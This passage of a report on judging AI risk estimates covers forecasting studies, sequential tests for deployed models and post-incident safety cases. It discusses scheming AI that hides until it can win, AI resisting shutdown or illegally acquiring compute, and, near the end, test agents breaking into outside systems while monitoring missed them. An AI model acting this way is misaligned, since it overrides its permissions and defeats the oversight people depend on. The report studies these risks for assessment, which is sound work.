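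Touzet and colleagues found that most published estimates cover only what a model can do, such as how well it performs on hacking tasks. A risk calculation also has to account for who would use the model, what they would attack and whether anyone would stop them. The public scenarios they reviewed usually covered a single area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and not the whole path to harm. Researchers also tended to overlook dependencies between the steps on that path.

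An invented model of a billion-dollar cyberattack shows which parts an assessor could check:

| Input | Invented value | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attackers per year | 200 | Police and industry records |
| Share who get useful help from the model | 10% | Red teams and samples of real conversations |
| Chance that an attacker with help succeeds | 1% | Exercises on realistic copies of company networks |
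| Chance that a success costs over $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | Losses from past attacks |

Multiplying the values gives 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000 per year. If each input could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine, or by 81 if all the errors went the same way. Analysts usually estimate this uncertainty by drawing each input at random thousands of times and reporting the range of results. If the errors are related but analysts draw the inputs independently, the range will be too narrow.

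The averages can also hide a dependence between the steps. Suppose a tenth of the attackers are experts, who always get useful help and then succeed 10% of the time, while the others never get help or succeed. The averages over all attackers would still be the 10% and 1% in the table. But the successes all come from the experts who get help, so the true risk is ten times higher than the calculation gives, about 1 in 500. Finding this error requires following the same attackers through both steps, because measuring each average more precisely would not reveal it.

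Most of the data developers have collected so far measures what models can do in tests. Touzet and colleagues say researchers still need to establish validated links between those tests and real-world risk. Until they do, the later steps of the calculation depend largely on expert judgement, so a precise benchmark score doesn't make the final probability precise.

Ord and colleagues suggest a test that would suit these models. If a risk model also predicts smaller and more common disasters, an assessor can compare those predictions with what happens. For example, a cyber risk model could forecast the number of AI-assisted attacks next year that cost over $1 million. If it predicted 20 and investigators found 200, she would have good reason to reject its estimate for billion-dollar attacks. If it predicted the number of smaller attacks correctly, she would have tested most of the path, but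 not the last step from a costly attack to a catastrophic one. She would have learned nothing about paths that the model leaves out. For instance, a tree that began with an attacker would not have included the CrowdStrike failure.

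## Events that can happen only once

Claim C is that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction this century. Suppose a rival forecast is 1%. The two forecasts give human survival to 2101 probabilities of 90% and 99%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. An assessor who started with even odds between the two would end with 52% on the lower one. Extinction caused by AI would favour the higher forecast by a ratio of 10, but no one would be alive to use that evidence.

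Survival is weak evidence even between forecasts that are much further apart. It favours 0.12% over 20% by a ratio of only 1.25. Humanity would have to survive about 31 comparable centuries for the record to favour 1% over 10% by a ratio of 20. Counting year by year doesn't help either. If the 1% and 10% forecasters both spread the risk evenly over 75 years, one quiet year favours the lower forecast by a ratio of about 1.001, and if the higher forecaster expects no danger before 2040, the years until then favour neither. Survival would be strong evidence only against a forecast of near-certain doom. For example, it would favour 1% over 99% by a ratio of 99.

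Some philosophers doubt that survival deserves even this much weight, because people can only look back on histories in which people survived. If 1,000 planets each had a 50% chance of extinction per century and another 1,000 each had a 1% chance, about 500 of the first group and 990 of the second would still have inhabitants after a century, all of whom would see a perfect record. On one view, an inhabitant can learn nothing about her planet from that record, since she would see the same one on either kind of planet. The correction to the American collider's safety argument relied on this reasoning. Opponents reply that she should also count the fact that her planet still has inhabitants, which was about twice as probable on a safe planet. They compare her to a prisoner who survives a firing squad. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the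 marksmen missed on purpose. The dispute matters most for records of the distant past. A forecaster who is alive today and still alive in 2101 will have learned something that might have turned out otherwise, so the ordinary ratio of 1.1 seems right for her.

### Whether the evidence so far favours either side

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 essay, argues that evidence from before the final outcome won't settle the matter either. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks reach roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, although nobody has seen one, because routine observations of orbits provide direct evidence about it. The essay claims that no comparable evidence exists for AI. Each year without a catastrophe is about equally probable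 whether or not AI will eventually kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1 and people keep roughly the odds they started with.

Those starting odds depend on the framework. The essay treats a framework as a programming language and halves a theory's prior for each extra bit in the program needed to state it. Suppose one group of theories puts the chance of extinction at 90% and another puts it at 1%. In one person's language the high-risk group is ten bits shorter, and in another's it is ten bits longer. A ten-bit difference gives the shorter group prior odds of 1,024 to 1, so the first person's overall estimate is 89.9% and the second's is 1.1%. Evidence that favoured the low-risk theories by a factor of 2 would only lower the first estimate to 89.8%.

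New evidence may also move the two people's estimates in opposite directions. If a model finds many previously unknown security flaws in widely used software, one person may conclude that AI is advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and raise his estimate. The other may expect the discovery to alarm governments into acting, and lower hers.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the evidence is equally probable on both views. The essay asserts that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors untouched, but this holds only for theories that don't say when the disaster will come. A theory that puts the risk at 90% per century gives ten safe centuries a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so its prior couldn't stay the same. The essay also accepts that the difficulty of translating one framework into another limits how far the two can disagree. Its two examples are the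 philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of superintelligent AI to risky surgery and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of it to an incoming asteroid. It describes the difficulty of translating between them as massive but doesn't measure it.

The essay also discusses definitions. People often define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite history can show that the loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later, so any practical test must misclassify some futures. This problem doesn't affect Claim C, which sets a date and requires that nobody is left alive, but it does affect some published forecasts. For example, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, counted a collapse as existential if the world's population stayed below 1 million for at least a million years.

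That study, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), also directly tests the essay's premise. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were domain experts, while nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The groups disagreed about what would happen by 2030 as well as by the end of the century. The table gives each group's median probability and the likelihood ratio between the two.

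| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens, favours the concerned by | If not, favours the sceptics by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of misalignment, as the study defined it | 40% | 1% | 40 | 1.7 |
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous abilities, such as self-replication and avoiding shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 | 1.3 |
| AI writes academic articles and popular apps on its own | 20% | 5% | 4 | 1.2 |
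| The government requires tests before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 | 4.5 |

Evidence that arrives before the outcome is known is therefore more probable on one view than on the other. An assessor who thought in 2023 that the two groups were equally likely to be right would have put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 12%. Based on the groups' conditional forecasts, she should raise that to about 24% if METR or a similar organization finds the dangerous abilities, and lower it to about 10% if none does by 2030.

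The groups themselves would change their minds much less than an assessor who treats each group's opinions as a package. If the government required tests before deployment, the sceptics would have made a poor forecast, but the median sceptic would still put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10%. The median concerned participant would stay at 21% whether or not tests were required. People can be wrong about regulation without being wrong about extinction, so the assessor may be learning which group is better at forecasting regulation rather than which is right about catastrophe.

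### Precursors agreed beforehand

The essay's remedy is to find precursors whose meaning both sides agree on before anyone checks whether they have occurred. One example is an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources. The two sides have to agree that a catastrophe would come after such an event, and on which way the event should move their estimates.

Suppose a precursor has a 60% chance of appearing within five years under one view and a 20% chance under the other. If it appears, the odds shift towards the first view by a factor of 3 (0.6 / 0.2). If it doesn't, they shift towards the second by a factor of 2 (0.8 / 0.4). An assessor who began with even odds would end with 75% on the first view if the precursor appeared and 33% if it didn't. Seven such independent precursors would shift the odds by a factor of about 2,200 if all of them appeared, and by 128 if none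 did. Either shift would be enough to overcome most differences in priors, although real precursors would probably share causes and so provide less evidence.

A necessary precursor also puts an upper limit on an event's probability. If extinction by 2035 can happen only after an AI acquires resources illegally, and the chance of an AI doing so by then is 5%, the chance of extinction by 2035 is at most 5%. The precursor may be common enough for people to estimate its probability, even though extinction is not.

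But a precursor gives useful warning only if it comes early enough. If an AI could kill everyone within days of acquiring the resources to do so, nobody would have time to revise an estimate. Concealment is a worse problem. If an AI is scheming and behaves perfectly until it can win, an assessor can learn nothing from the absence of a precursor, so the essay's premise does hold in this case.

People may also disagree about whether the precursor has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who fears AI imagines a system holding out against powerful governments, while a sceptic imagines something harmless that technically meets the wording. Both may accept the question but understand it differently. As with safety claims, people need to write down who will decide and from what evidence.

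### The search for informative questions

Finding good precursors has proved difficult. Rosenberg and colleagues gave participants eight weeks to look for questions, most due to resolve by 2030, whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, and most participants were satisfied with the other side. Yet the sceptics' median forecast moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Half of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4 rather than to the discussions.

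The question about METR in the table was the best one for bringing the sides together. The researchers calculated that its answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

The 5% figure is low partly because of the arithmetic of small probabilities. A coherent person's present credence must equal the average of the credences she expects to have later, so someone at 0.1% can expect at most a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%. The sceptics gave the METR finding a 1% chance, so it adds almost nothing to the average, but if it happened, their median forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The concerned group would then be at 25%. The gap between the groups would be almost the same in percentage points, but the ratio would have fallen from more than 200 to 25. The 5% measures how much people expected to learn, and they could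 learn far more from a surprising result.

Each group also found it informative to know whether people they trusted would change their minds. If respected alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group's median forecast would be 6%, compared with 32% otherwise. Such a question can't replace evidence about AI, because the researchers would need their own reason to change their minds.

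The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, the loss of half the population or very low well-being. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Much of the dispute over Claim C may therefore be about its deadline, and an assessor could learn something about that from the next few years of AI progress.

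FRI tried again with a different method in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how much they expected to learn from the questions, on a scale where 100% was the value of being told whether AI would cause extinction by 2100. By this measure, among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites.

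Even so, the best question in the comparison, which asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffective response, scored only 6.34%. That event would itself be a catastrophe, so it is a poor early warning. The best question for 2030 scored 3.55%. It asked whether AI systems would deprive large numbers of people of basic freedoms, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The exact scores shouldn't carry much weight because there were only eight judges, but they suggest that well-chosen questions can be much better than popular ones and still leave most of the uncertainty in place.

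Asking two people for conditional probabilities may not reveal where they disagree. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out that people who disagree often see the world in different terms, so a question that comes naturally from one person's picture of AI may have no clear place in another's.

### Testing the forecaster instead

An assessor can't test a forecast of extinction, but she can check the forecaster's record on questions that have resolved. She can check calibration, for example whether about 10% of the events given a 10% probability happened. Calibration isn't enough, because a forecaster who gives every election candidate the average chance of winning can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely winners from unlikely ones. Scoring rules reward forecasts that make this distinction as well as calibration. One common rule is the Brier score, the squared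 penalty that de Finetti favoured. Another is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so a forecaster who called an event impossible gets an infinite penalty if it happens.

The largest such record on existential risk comes from a tournament that FRI ran in 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* examines the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved. Four concerned AI progress. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened:

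| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 65 in the experts' favour. But all four reflect the same rapid progress, so they are closer to a single observation, and each one alone favours the experts by a factor of only 2 to 4.

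The rest of the record doesn't support placing more trust in the experts' higher estimates of extinction. Experts were further off than superforecasters on the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Among individual participants, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of existential risk.

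Individual forecasters also didn't beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy a good deal, but it still didn't clearly beat the rule that extended the trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecaster can score well on such questions by expecting the future to resemble the past, an approach that would also correctly predict human survival every year until the year humans went extinct.

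The underestimates of AI progress also leave out much of what an extinction forecast depends on. Someone could correctly predict how quickly models improve without knowing whether they will be hostile or whether people could stop them. The blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, similarly argues that a trend line through the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but would describe current systems and not the future ones people worry about.

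Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that track records couldn't reveal skill at forecasting very rare events, even if the events were alike. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. The other is clearly better, but an assessor would need about 100 million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of detecting the difference with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

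Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the choice of questions and in their outcomes far outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel, and about 100,000 questions would be enough with either score. Only the questions with true probabilities below 1% matter, so an assessor who asked only those would need roughly 1,000. A forecaster who habitually says 1% is even easier to detect when the true probabilities are close to zero. If she gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and her forecasts are right, the chance that none happens is only 5%. Telling 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million takes about a hundred times as many questions.

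Statistics can detect exaggeration of rare risks if there are enough comparable questions. The stronger part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that comparable questions are lacking. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would prepare for a landing, despite her record. Forecasts about accidents, epidemics or coups might show whether a forecaster exaggerates rare disasters in general, but they would be little evidence of whether she understands superintelligent AI.

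One alternative is reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends. Skilled forecasters earn points by predicting each other's judgments, so they can be scored without waiting for outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some real settings, such as forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies. The method assumes that forecasters who work harder get closer to the truth, and therefore closer to one another. Where there is little evidence to find, they may score better by repeating the median from the last tournament, and their forecasts would then converge for reasons unrelated to AI.

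### How an ignorant expert can pass

A track record is even weaker evidence if the forecaster can choose what to predict. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) consider a tester who follows Popper strictly and pays only for theories that rule out some outcome. For example, an expert claims to have looked inside an urn that may hold balls of ten colours. He receives $1,000 for naming a colour that he says can't be drawn, and pays a $9,000 penalty if someone then draws it.

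An expert who knows nothing can still expect to profit by choosing the colour at random. The urn might contain only balls of the colour he names, which might seem a good reason to refuse. But because he chooses at random, the chance that the next ball matches his choice is 1 in 10 whatever the urn contains. His expected penalty is therefore $900, and he makes $100 on average, while the tester pays for a falsifiable theory that contains no information.

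More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tester records every day, forever, whether something happened. The expert divides the future into blocks of 10 days, 11 days, 12 days and so on, and for each block he declares one randomly chosen sequence of yes and no impossible. Any block could refute his theory. But the chance that the first block matches its forbidden sequence is 1 in 1,024, the chance for the second is 1 in 2,048, and the chances for all the blocks add up to 1 in 512. Whatever happens, he will probably never be wrong. He can make the risk as small as he likes by starting with longer blocks, so no fixed penalty for being wrong will deter him.

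Olszewski and Sandroni prove a similar result for contracts that pay an expert when later data agree with his theory. They also find a contract that does screen out ignorant experts, which they illustrate with a version of Popper's example, the claim that all swans are white. The tester looks at one swan at a time. The expert receives a small sum in advance. The tester then uses the expert's theory to calculate a number m large enough that, under the theory, a run of at least m white swans followed by one of another colour is very improbable. If that happens, the expert pays a penalty.

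An expert who knows the true probabilities accepts the contract because he is unlikely to pay. An ignorant expert can't protect himself by choosing a theory at random. Whatever probabilities he assigns to the theories, some run of white swans is long enough to exceed the m of nearly any theory he might pick, and if the next swan is black, he will almost certainly pay. The proof assumes that he judges the contract by its worst possible outcome, so he refuses it.

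The contract works only if the tester can wait indefinitely, so it is useless for rare disasters. Suppose a white swan stands for a year without a catastrophe and a black swan for a year with one. If a theory puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the probability of going m years without one falls below 1% only when m is at least about 46,000. If a catastrophe happened sooner, the expert would face no penalty.

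In these models, a theory consists only of its predictions, and the tester never learns where they came from. Real assessors have a simpler defence because they can ask questions, read the safety case's argument and check the experiments. They can also choose what the developer must predict, which stops the developer from filling a record with predictions that were never likely to fail.

### Whether policy should use the numbers

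Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but there are no comparable cases for AI extinction. The second is to use theory. Astronomers combine physical theory with data on thousands of small impacts to estimate the chance of a large asteroid strike, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgement, but estimates vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' upper quartile for extinction by 2100 was 12%, while the superforecasters' lower quartile was close to zero. The participants' written reasons contained much the same speculation that other people offer.

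Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government forbids companies to release their models openly, it should justify the ban with more than an intuitive estimate of the risk. They also suspect that these estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. They support forecasts of nearer and more clearly defined events, such as the effects of AI on employment.

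Supporters of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist at FRI, says that people at hearings and workshops on AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say what figure they are assuming. Stating the figure lets others dispute it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, adds that numerical forecasts make people accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. That is a good reason to publish forecasts for 2030, but a weaker reason to publish one for extinction, because short-term accuracy has revealed little about the longer forecasts.

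A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes the sharper objection that uncertainty about extinction risk also weakens their own position. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate it. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to be worthwhile if the risk is high.

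When no one can justify a probability, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI, in which case development continues. A regulator who demands a safety case puts it on the developer, so approval is withheld. Better forecasting can't decide between these rules, although the stakes might. One sceptic in the FRI study thought that governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, which would make much of the argument over the exact figure irrelevant.

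Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting ignorance separately. Suppose you have seen three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, and as many as four could. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star and 4/6 its Plausibility. An expert who says that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25% might have strong evidence on both sides, with Belief and Plausibility both at 25%. Or she might have almost no evidence, with a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%. A government would want to know which of these is the case. Reporting the wide range is more honest than reporting only 25%, but the range is even harder to test, since neither survival nor extinction would count against it.

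A government couldn't decide what to do from a probability of extinction alone, even a reliable one. Another reader of the essay points out that if people were certain to deflect an approaching asteroid, the chance of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection because the risk was so low. Claim C has the same problem, because its 10% includes the effect of whatever people do to prevent the disaster. An official deciding whether to require a safeguard needs two figures, such as 8% with it and 11% without. Only one of those futures will happen, and if humanity survives it, both figures will look equally reasonable.

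## Judging the case after deployment and after an incident

Claims A and B are about a model already in use, so evidence keeps arriving after a regulator has accepted the safety case. Someone may eventually have to decide that the case no longer holds. That decision is much easier to make fairly if the developer and the regulator agreed before release on what would end the approval.

### Conditions for withdrawal

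Developers already have something like this. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, their policies set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards are insufficient to manage the risks. But "insufficient" is a judgement, and the company makes it when it has a finished model to sell. Mowshowitz describes the original idea as if-then commitments, in which a company promises to do one thing if another happens. He notes that Anthropic reworded its risk thresholds in the August 2026 report, and he expects any leading developer to modify or ignore a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed. He also accepts that rules nobody could ever relax would have to be lax from the start. A compromise would be to let a developer change the conditions for its next model, but not for one already in use.

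Some of the conditions for revisiting a safety case should not require harm. If one of the case's assumptions turns out to be false, the case no longer supports its claim, even if nobody has been harmed. For example, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the risk report, reports that Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing the gap. Anthropic did not need an attack to justify the change. But eleven months is a long time to rely on a false assumption, so someone also has to check the assumptions regularly.

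Conditions for Claims A and B might look like this:

| Observation | Who would notice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The running score against Claim A reaches 20 | Graders | The regulator suspends public access |
| The filters are off for some users for more than a day | An automatic daily check | Claim A lapses for those users until graders have read a sample of their conversations |
| An agent enters an outside system and the developer misses it for a week | Outside auditors of the logs | The developer must argue for Claim B again without relying on its monitoring |
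| One confirmed catastrophe | Outside investigators | The regulator withdraws approval |

### Testing with no fixed end

The running score in the table solves a problem with ordinary tests. A Neyman-Pearson test assumes that the assessor chooses the number of conversations beforehand and looks at the result once. After release, she keeps checking the result as graders read more conversations. Suppose she checks the total after every 100,000 conversations and rejects Claim A whenever a total that high would have a probability below 5% at the claim's limit. Each check has less than a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the claim for a model exactly at the limit, but she gets many chances to make the mistake. The probability that she has made it is about 7% after a million conversations and about 12% after three million, and it approaches 100% if she keeps checking indefinitely.

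A betting score doesn't have this problem. The assessor starts with a score of 1 and makes the same graded bet against Claim A as before, with a rate of 1 in 100,000 as her alternative. After n conversations with k dangerous answers, her score is

10^k × e^(−9n / 1,000,000).

Each dangerous answer multiplies the score by 10, because it is ten times as probable at the higher rate. Each harmless conversation reduces the score by about nine parts in a million, so about 256,000 of them cancel out one dangerous answer.

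She rejects the claim if the score ever reaches 20. If the claim is true, the chance that she rejects it is at most 5%, however long she continues and however often she checks the score. This follows from Ville's inequality. Suppose she stops betting as soon as she reaches 20. If the true rate is exactly at the limit, her bets are fair, so her final score must average no more than 1 over all the ways the conversations could go. If she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, those wins alone would push the average above 1. If the true rate is below the limit, the bets are worse than fair and she reaches 20 even less often.

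In practice, the rule gives her a schedule:

| Dangerous answers so far | She rejects Claim A if they all come within |
|---|---|
| 2 | 179,000 conversations |
| 3 | 435,000 |
| 4 | 691,000 |
| 5 | 946,000 |

The developer can use the same score. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000 or higher, the score would have at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1/20. If the model gives no dangerous answers, the score reaches 1/20 after about 333,000 conversations. Reaching 1/20 is good evidence against a tenfold excess, but it doesn't establish Claim A.

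A bet that the rate is ten times the limit can miss a smaller excess. At three times the limit, a model gives a dangerous answer about once in 333,000 conversations. The score holds steady only if there is one every 256,000, so it will tend to fall, and the assessor may never reject the claim. She could instead put half of her stake on a rate of 2 in a million. That half would typically grow enough for her to reject the claim after three or four million conversations.

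A good record also delays the alarm, because it lowers the score. After three million harmless conversations, it would take 14 dangerous answers in quick succession to raise the score to 20, compared with two at the start. If someone publishes a jailbreak in the fifth month, the assessor doesn't want the first four months to count in the model's favour. She can divide her stake into six parts and bet one part each month. Three dangerous answers within about 236,000 conversations at the start of any month would then be enough to reject the claim, and her overall chance of wrongly rejecting it would still be at most 5%.

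The 5% guarantee requires that the chance of a dangerous answer in the next conversation is at most one in a million, whatever has happened so far. This can hold even if conversations aren't fully independent, but users who come back for a second dangerous answer would break it. The developer should therefore state Claim A in this stronger form, so that a cluster of failures counts against the claim and the developer can't use it as an excuse.

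### Explaining a failure away

When the score reaches 20, the developer will probably have an explanation, and it may be right. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) gives the example of an amateur scientist who measures the boiling point of water as 98 degrees, most likely because the thermometer is faulty. Downer studied how officials, experts and journalists protected the credibility of nuclear risk calculations after the 2011 accident in Japan, and identified four defences.

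Some people denied that the calculations had failed, because the tsunami was much larger than the one assumed in Fukushima's design basis, the stated set of conditions that engineers design a reactor to withstand. The American Nuclear Society suggested that the outcome "could actually be considered a 'success'" given the scale of the disaster. Downer accepts this as a defence of the people who built the plant to the specifications they received, but rejects it as a defence of the people who assessed the risk, because choosing realistic conditions was part of their job.

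An AI developer can legitimately use this defence if the safety case excluded the event in writing before release. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 excluded harm in which malicious people play a central role, so a terrorist attack planned with the model's help wouldn't contradict the report's rating. But the exclusion doesn't make such an attack less likely. The regulator should ask which other claim covers the attack, and if none does, the developer has left part of the risk out of the total.

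Other commentators accepted that the calculations for Fukushima were wrong but argued that this had no bearing on other reactors. They blamed old reactors and Japanese regulators. Downer points out that the reactors were an American design, still used at 23 American plants, and that regulators had repeatedly reviewed that design and declared it safe. Western officials had made a similar argument about Chernobyl, calling it "a Soviet accident, not a nuclear accident". Three years before Chernobyl, however, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency had written that the design of such reactors made a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible".

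A developer who says that an old model's failure is irrelevant to a new model should have to name the difference between the two models and show that it affects the cause of the failure. If the developer excludes the old model's dangerous answers because of that difference, they must also exclude its harmless conversations from the evidence that the new model is safe.

A third defence is that the calculation would have been right if people had followed the rules. Risk assessments assume proper maintenance, for example, and the press reported that Fukushima's operator had covered up breaches of regulations for years. Downer replies that people sometimes break rules, and that an assessment which ignores this is as faulty as one that gets the frequency of earthquakes wrong. No set of rules covers every situation, so even obedient staff sometimes have to improvise. These problems hardly affect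 an estimate for a machine that often breaks down, but they can account for most of the risk when the claimed failure rate is tiny.

The same is true of Claim A. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers at exactly one in a million with its filters on and at 1 in 10,000 with them off, and that staff leave them off for 5% of conversations. The overall rate is

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.000006,

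or six in a million. The developer can truthfully say that the claim held whenever the filters were on, while the public gets six times as many dangerous answers as the limit allows. The defence is reasonable only if the developer also stated how often the filters would be off and the logs agree.

The last defence is that experts have found the fault and fixed it. After Fukushima, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that it had given too little weight to threats to emergency generators in its assessments, and began to revise them. It then licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to apply the lessons of the accident, and its chairman voted against the decision. Downer agrees that corrections improve assessments, but argues that nobody can tell by how much, because the remaining errors are unknown.

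A developer can reasonably make a new safety case for a repaired model. The failure-free record from before the repair should count toward that case only to the extent that the developer can show the repair introduced no new faults. A list of earlier repairs, including those that didn't work, would help an assessor judge how much to trust the latest one.

Downer sometimes expects too much of a risk assessment. A probabilistic safety case doesn't have to be free of errors, and a figure that is wrong by a factor of five can still help a regulator who allows for errors of that size. He is more persuasive about how large the errors can be. Safety margins usually allow for mistakes about causes that engineers have considered, but a cause that nobody considered can make an estimate wrong by several orders of magnitude.

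Any of these defences may be correct for a particular failure. But if a developer can choose among them after each failure, no failure will count against the safety case. The safety case should therefore state its exclusions and assumptions from the beginning, alongside the withdrawal conditions. An explanation that the developer thinks of later may still be true, but the developer should use it to argue for a new safety case, not to save the old one.

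### Anthropic's ratings and the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests and found that its models had also broken into outside systems. These incidents tested what developers had written about their models, although none was a catastrophe.

Anthropic has rated the risk from misalignment in words since its 2025 pilot report. The 2026 ratings run from its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards.

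| 2026 | Subject | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| June | Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 | Very low |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August | Risk report on current models | Low |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | Low |

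The summary of the June document gave the rating as "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to "very low" to match the body of the text. The error was presumably a slip, but nobody could have detected it by watching the models, because neither rating came with a probability or a list of events that would count against it.

Anthropic could legitimately say that the incidents didn't contradict its ratings, because they were mostly outside what it was rating. The ratings concern catastrophic harm, and the August report's analysis of misalignment covers harm that a model does on purpose. By Mowshowitz's account, the analysis excludes careless code and honest mistakes, and the report doesn't include cyberattacks among its main threats. He considers this scope too narrow, because much of the damage in the OpenAI incident was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

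The incidents damaged the argument that, as Mowshowitz summarizes part of it, a model would have to think a great deal about causing a catastrophe before it succeeded even once, and someone would catch it doing so. He reports that models under test had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

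If monitoring catches 90% of such events, independently of one another, the chance of missing all three of those incidents is 1 in 1,000. If it catches half, the chance is 1 in 8. An assessor who rejects any claimed detection rate that gives three misses less than a 5% chance would reject rates above about 63%. If a single oversight hid all three incidents, however, they count as one miss, which rules out only rates above 95%. Anthropic might also answer that it monitors tests differently from ordinary use, which would be fair if the safety case had already made that distinction.

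The incidents could also have tested a numerical claim. Suppose Anthropic had stated beforehand that its models would break into an outside system in fewer than one in a million test runs. Suppose also that the 141,006 occasions were separate runs. Three break-ins would then have given a score of about 280 against the claim, far above the limit of 20. This claim was made up after the incidents, so the score isn't evidence against anything Anthropic wrote. But it shows that a precursor claim can fail clearly long before a catastrophe.

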